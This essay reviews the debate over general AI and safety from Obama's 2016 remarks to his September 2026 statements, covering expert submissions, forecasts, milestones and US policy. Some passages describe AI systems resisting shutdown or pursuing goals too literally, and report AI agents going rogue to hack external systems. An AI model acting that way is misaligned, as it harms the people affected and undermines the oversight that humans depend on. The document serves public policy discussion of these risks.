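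Felten's account of a speech on another subject suggests how much one adviser could influence what Obama said. After the terrorist attack in San Bernardino, Obama gave a speech that touched on technology. Felten told Princeton Info that he was one of many people working on the speech and that he spent many hours shaping "just a few words" of it.

Obama probably put hackers ahead of hostile machines because of an earlier data breach rather than the AI workshops. In the spring of 2015, the government discovered that intruders had hacked the Office of Personnel Management, which kept personnel and security clearance records for most federal employees. Felten arrived at the White House at about that time and worked on the response, including a national cybersecurity plan that Obama announced in February 2016, three months before the first AI workshop.

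## The rival views and how the disagreement has fared since

Obama and his advisers took a middle position in 2016, saying that general AI was a long way off but that somebody should watch for it. Some researchers wanted the government to do more, and others thought that talk of superintelligence misled the public. Both sides wrote to OSTP that summer, and MIRI published extracts from their submissions.

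### Three views from 2016

Safety researchers wanted work on controlling advanced AI to begin long before anyone could build it. Nick Bostrom, replying for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, listed four problems that he called "shovel ready":

- how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of its work
- how to build a system that won't resist when people try to stop it
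- how to keep a system from taking its goal so literally that it does damage
- how to let a system work out what people want when they don't say so and aren't always rational

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that AI systems would not behave well by default. Designers give a system a goal and leave it to find the means. People take so much for granted about what they want that they can't write it all down, so the system may do what they asked and ruin something they forgot to mention, as happened to King Midas. Aguirre also expected people to hand over more and more control to AI systems because it would be efficient.

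Nate Soares of MIRI feared that machines might "pursue their programmed goals all too well". He wrote that this worry had little to do with Hollywood plots in which machines become conscious and rebel. Outside the specialist institutes, Manuel Beltran of Boeing told OSTP that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

These institutes mostly asked for research. Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so unsure about AI's future and because nearer-term AI might save many lives. He did want policymakers to encourage companies and countries to work together rather than race each other. This helps explain why MIRI welcomed the October report and called its recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

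The sceptics thought the subject was a distraction. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He did not want officials to describe a speculative risk as a known one. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient. Soares had already said he did not make that assumption, so he and Day were not really arguing about the same thing.

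The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for researchers, complained that successes like AlphaGo's had misled people into thinking machines had general intelligence. It warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and it was more open than MIRI to restricting machine decisions, asking the government to consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings so that people could oversee them.

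Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a different complaint in *Nature* that October. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), they argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use in places such as hospitals and courtrooms. Nobody had an agreed way to assess how those systems affected people over time. The National Science and Technology Council had partly addressed their concern. It discussed justice and accountability where AI helps to make decisions about people, and it saw fairness and safety as related engineering problems because both involve preventing unintended behaviour.

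Crawford and Calo's complaint was about where attention was going, so it doesn't depend on when general AI arrives. Ten years of events can help settle the disagreement between the other two camps.

### How far off general AI is

The covering letter to the October report called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The letter's safer prediction, that machines would exceed human performance "on more and more tasks", has come true.

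The clearest change is that one system now does many jobs. People use Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to write software and answer everyday questions.

Other abilities have come more slowly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. In 2016, Carnegie Mellon had used a highway construction zone as its example of a hard safety problem. Waymo's cars are narrow AI, and by the company's own analysis they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the Council's definition of general AI covers the "full range of cognitive tasks," which includes dealing with unusual situations, and machines do not yet handle all of it.

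The letter may therefore turn out to be right, but the reasons behind it have held up poorly. The Council relied on a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and on decades of failure to get from one to the other. General-purpose models have since closed much of that gap. The AAAI was right that AlphaGo's success was little evidence of general intelligence, since AlphaGo could only play Go, but that objection doesn't apply to a model that can write both computer programs and correspondence.

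Expert opinion has changed less than one might expect. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Both dates fall within the three to five decades Obama mentioned.

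That supports him somewhat, but he shouldn't get too much credit. The institute used a higher standard than general AI, which only has to match a person, so the same experts might well expect general AI sooner. They also answered in April and May, so their dates don't reflect anything that has happened since. In the survey the Council cited in 2016, half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The two questions differ too much to show whether experts have become more cautious.

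Some people inside the companies expect far less time. Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) quotes a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is one person's account of what colleagues think, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample. But the disagreement is about as wide as it was in 2016, when the Council reported that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Some people still defend the 2030 date, which is now about four years away.

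### Whether people could see it coming

Obama's case for leaving the problem to later generations depended on their being able to see general AI approach. His advisers had asked researchers what to look for. As MIRI quotes the October report, the answers fell into three groups:

| Milestone | What it meant in 2016 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broader tasks | One system copes with a wider range of less structured work, such as a robot that matches a person at all routine housecleaning | Largely met for work done on a computer; apparently not met for housecleaning |
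| One method for many domains | A single method replaces several that each suited a different use | Met |
| Transfer of learning | What a system learns for one purpose can be applied broadly to new ones | Largely met |

Most of this progress comes from large language models, which developers train to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing, and then train further to follow instructions. In 2016 a company that wanted to translate letters, filter spam and summarise reports would normally have needed separate systems. A single language model can now do all three, along with tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could already do a rough version of a new task when a user typed in a few examples.

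An official who went through the Council's list in 2020 could have made a good case that researchers had found their single method and were making real progress on transfer. That would have been useful to know, because it meant that the Council's "chasm" was narrowing. But it would not have shown whether general AI was five years away or thirty, and six years later it still hasn't arrived. The list had no thresholds or dates, and researchers could approach each milestone for years without anyone being able to say exactly when they had reached it.

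A housecleaning robot probably looked like a modest goal, since most adults can clean a house and far fewer can write software. But AI could write software before it could clean a house, so an official who had planned to start preparing when the robot arrived would still not have started.

People saw AI advancing, and hundreds of millions of them were using it, but they had not agreed on when to act. Obama's condition, "if we can see that coming," turned out to be too simple, because people can watch the same progress and disagree about what is coming.

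The Council had also warned that competition might make companies more secretive. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Anyone who judges the state of AI by the products on sale is therefore out of date. The companies still publish many of their results, and their employees talk to reporters, but a government can't base its plans on leaks.

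In 2016 the Council asked companies to tell the government about milestones they expected to reach. The Trump administration has gone further, with a system through which developers can give the government access to advanced models for security assessments. The system is optional, according to Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*, so officials still formally depend on what a company decides to show them.

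### Whether the same policies still suit everyone

The Council argued in 2016 that the government should do almost the same things whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. That argument still holds up well for research. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) mentions cases of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "going rogue to hack external systems". A program doesn't have to be sentient to break into a computer, so Day's reply to the safety researchers didn't address this risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want to prevent break-ins, and so would have good reason to fund work on Bostrom's problems.

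Those incidents also complicate Obama's advice to worry about hostile people before hostile machines. His example in 2016 was an algorithm that somebody had told to get at the nuclear codes. An agent that hacks a system without being told to doesn't fit either category well, because it has no hostile owner and isn't necessarily trying to take over the world.

The argument helps much less with the decisions that governments now face. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had spoken at the technical workshop in Pittsburgh ten years earlier and now runs Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow their work on making models more capable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed. Slowing down costs money and might make a country lose its lead. People who fear losing control of AI may think slowing down is well worth it, while people who don't will see little reason to do it.

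In 2016, Hagemann cited OpenAI as evidence that the private sector was ahead of the government on these questions. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that said it had no "need to generate financial return". It has since become one of the largest commercial developers of AI, and its chief executive has publicly backed a slowdown. Hagemann was right that people in the companies would think hard about the danger, but he gave less thought to whether a company could act on those concerns while its competitors carried on.

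In 2016 Soares opposed broad regulation, partly because the future was so uncertain. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI and the sceptics could share a programme in 2016 because neither was asking for anything that would badly hurt the other.

US policy in 2026 has not followed either camp neatly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the events. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most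 advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

If a company needs the government's consent in practice, that is close to a licensing requirement, whatever the order calls it. The Council's argument could not justify such a requirement for the most capable models. However, export controls are normally meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and a government could use them for that purpose even if it dismissed every warning about losing control of superintelligence.

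### Obama's statements of September 2026

Obama spoke about AI again on 10 September 2026, at a private fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The New York Times reported his remarks three days later from a transcript his office supplied. Reuters quoted him describing AI as something "moving very fast in private hands" that, "if we don't get on top of it, I think can be dangerous".

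He advised Jeffries on what to do "once you are speaker", if the Democrats won the House in November. They should put together a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI and be able to say, "Here's our plan for safety." They should have another plan for making sure children "are not corrupted by this". He also wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to have "a very clear plan" on safety and the economy.

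Obama said he was not a "doomer", according to Raw Story. He also discussed jobs, asking how the country would respond if many more people could not find full-time work "because they've been rendered redundant". His party may find the advice awkward to follow, since AI companies and their allies had spent heavily on that year's elections.

In a public statement on Monday 14 September 2026, Obama wanted the federal government to act early and draw up "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" to deal with "serious safety concerns", anticipate AI's effects on jobs and children, and spread its benefits widely. He also urged the United States to "take the lead" in setting safety standards for the world. *Hmmm* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, reproduced part of USA Today's report on the statement.

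Free Press Journal quotes his most direct criticism of the existing approach: "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough." He warned of a "potential catastrophe" without proper safeguards. He also said "we can't stuff AI back in a box", but people could decide together how to develop and use it. He does not propose a specific rule, such as a compulsory test or a licence, in either account.

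The biggest change from 2016 is that Obama was now asking the next Congress and the next presidential candidates to act, whereas he had expected his children's or grandchildren's generation to see general AI coming and "figure it out". In the Wired interview he wanted regulation mainly so that the technology would not disadvantage certain groups, but in September he put safety first.

His view of regulation may have changed less than it seems. He had told Wired that the government should start with a light touch and become more involved as a technology matures. His call for laws ten years later fits that advice. It also fits his remark to the Pittsburgh audience that government has to deal with consequences that a company can ignore.

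Obama still worried about work in 2026, when he was asking what to do about people who could not find full-time jobs. In 2016 he had stressed inequality more than unemployment.

In the reported remarks, Obama does not mention general AI or superintelligence by name, or give a new date for either. "Dangerous" and "catastrophe" could refer equally to machines that escape control or to a cyberattack. These statements do not prove that he had adopted Bostrom's view or abandoned his own estimate of three to five decades.

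Obama does not seem to have made AI a main theme of his later campaigning. *Obama, in Midwest, assails 'cruelty' and indecency from Trump and his allies* (Ganun and Peoples, 2026) covers his rallies in Ohio and Michigan on 24 October, where he mostly defended Democratic candidates against personal attacks. No later statement by him on AI safety has been found.

### The case against new laws

Donald Trump gave the opposing view on 13 September, the day the newspaper published Obama's remarks. A reporter at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to the Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details.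 He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

Trump's argument about China is stronger than his argument about negative forces. He did not identify those forces, and they would have to include the heads of several leading American AI companies. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the world may get the same dangerous systems a little later, from developers Washington can't control. Trump also thought that winning would help with the risks. It could, if the winner used its lead to make its systems safe, but winning is no reassurance if the lead is only a few months or if nobody knows how to control the winning system.

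Soares had worried about such a race in 2016 and proposed cooperation between countries as well as companies. In 2026, Obama proposed that America set the standards. Either approach would eventually need China's cooperation, which a federal law can't compel. But a law could bind all American companies at once, so none would have to fear that slowing down would only help its domestic rivals.

Welborn objected on political grounds, writing that AI was just the sort of thing "Democrats would want to establish control over". People who distrust the government may well prefer private control of AI to government control. But by September, leaving the companies alone was no longer the alternative to regulation, because Trump's own administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models three months earlier.
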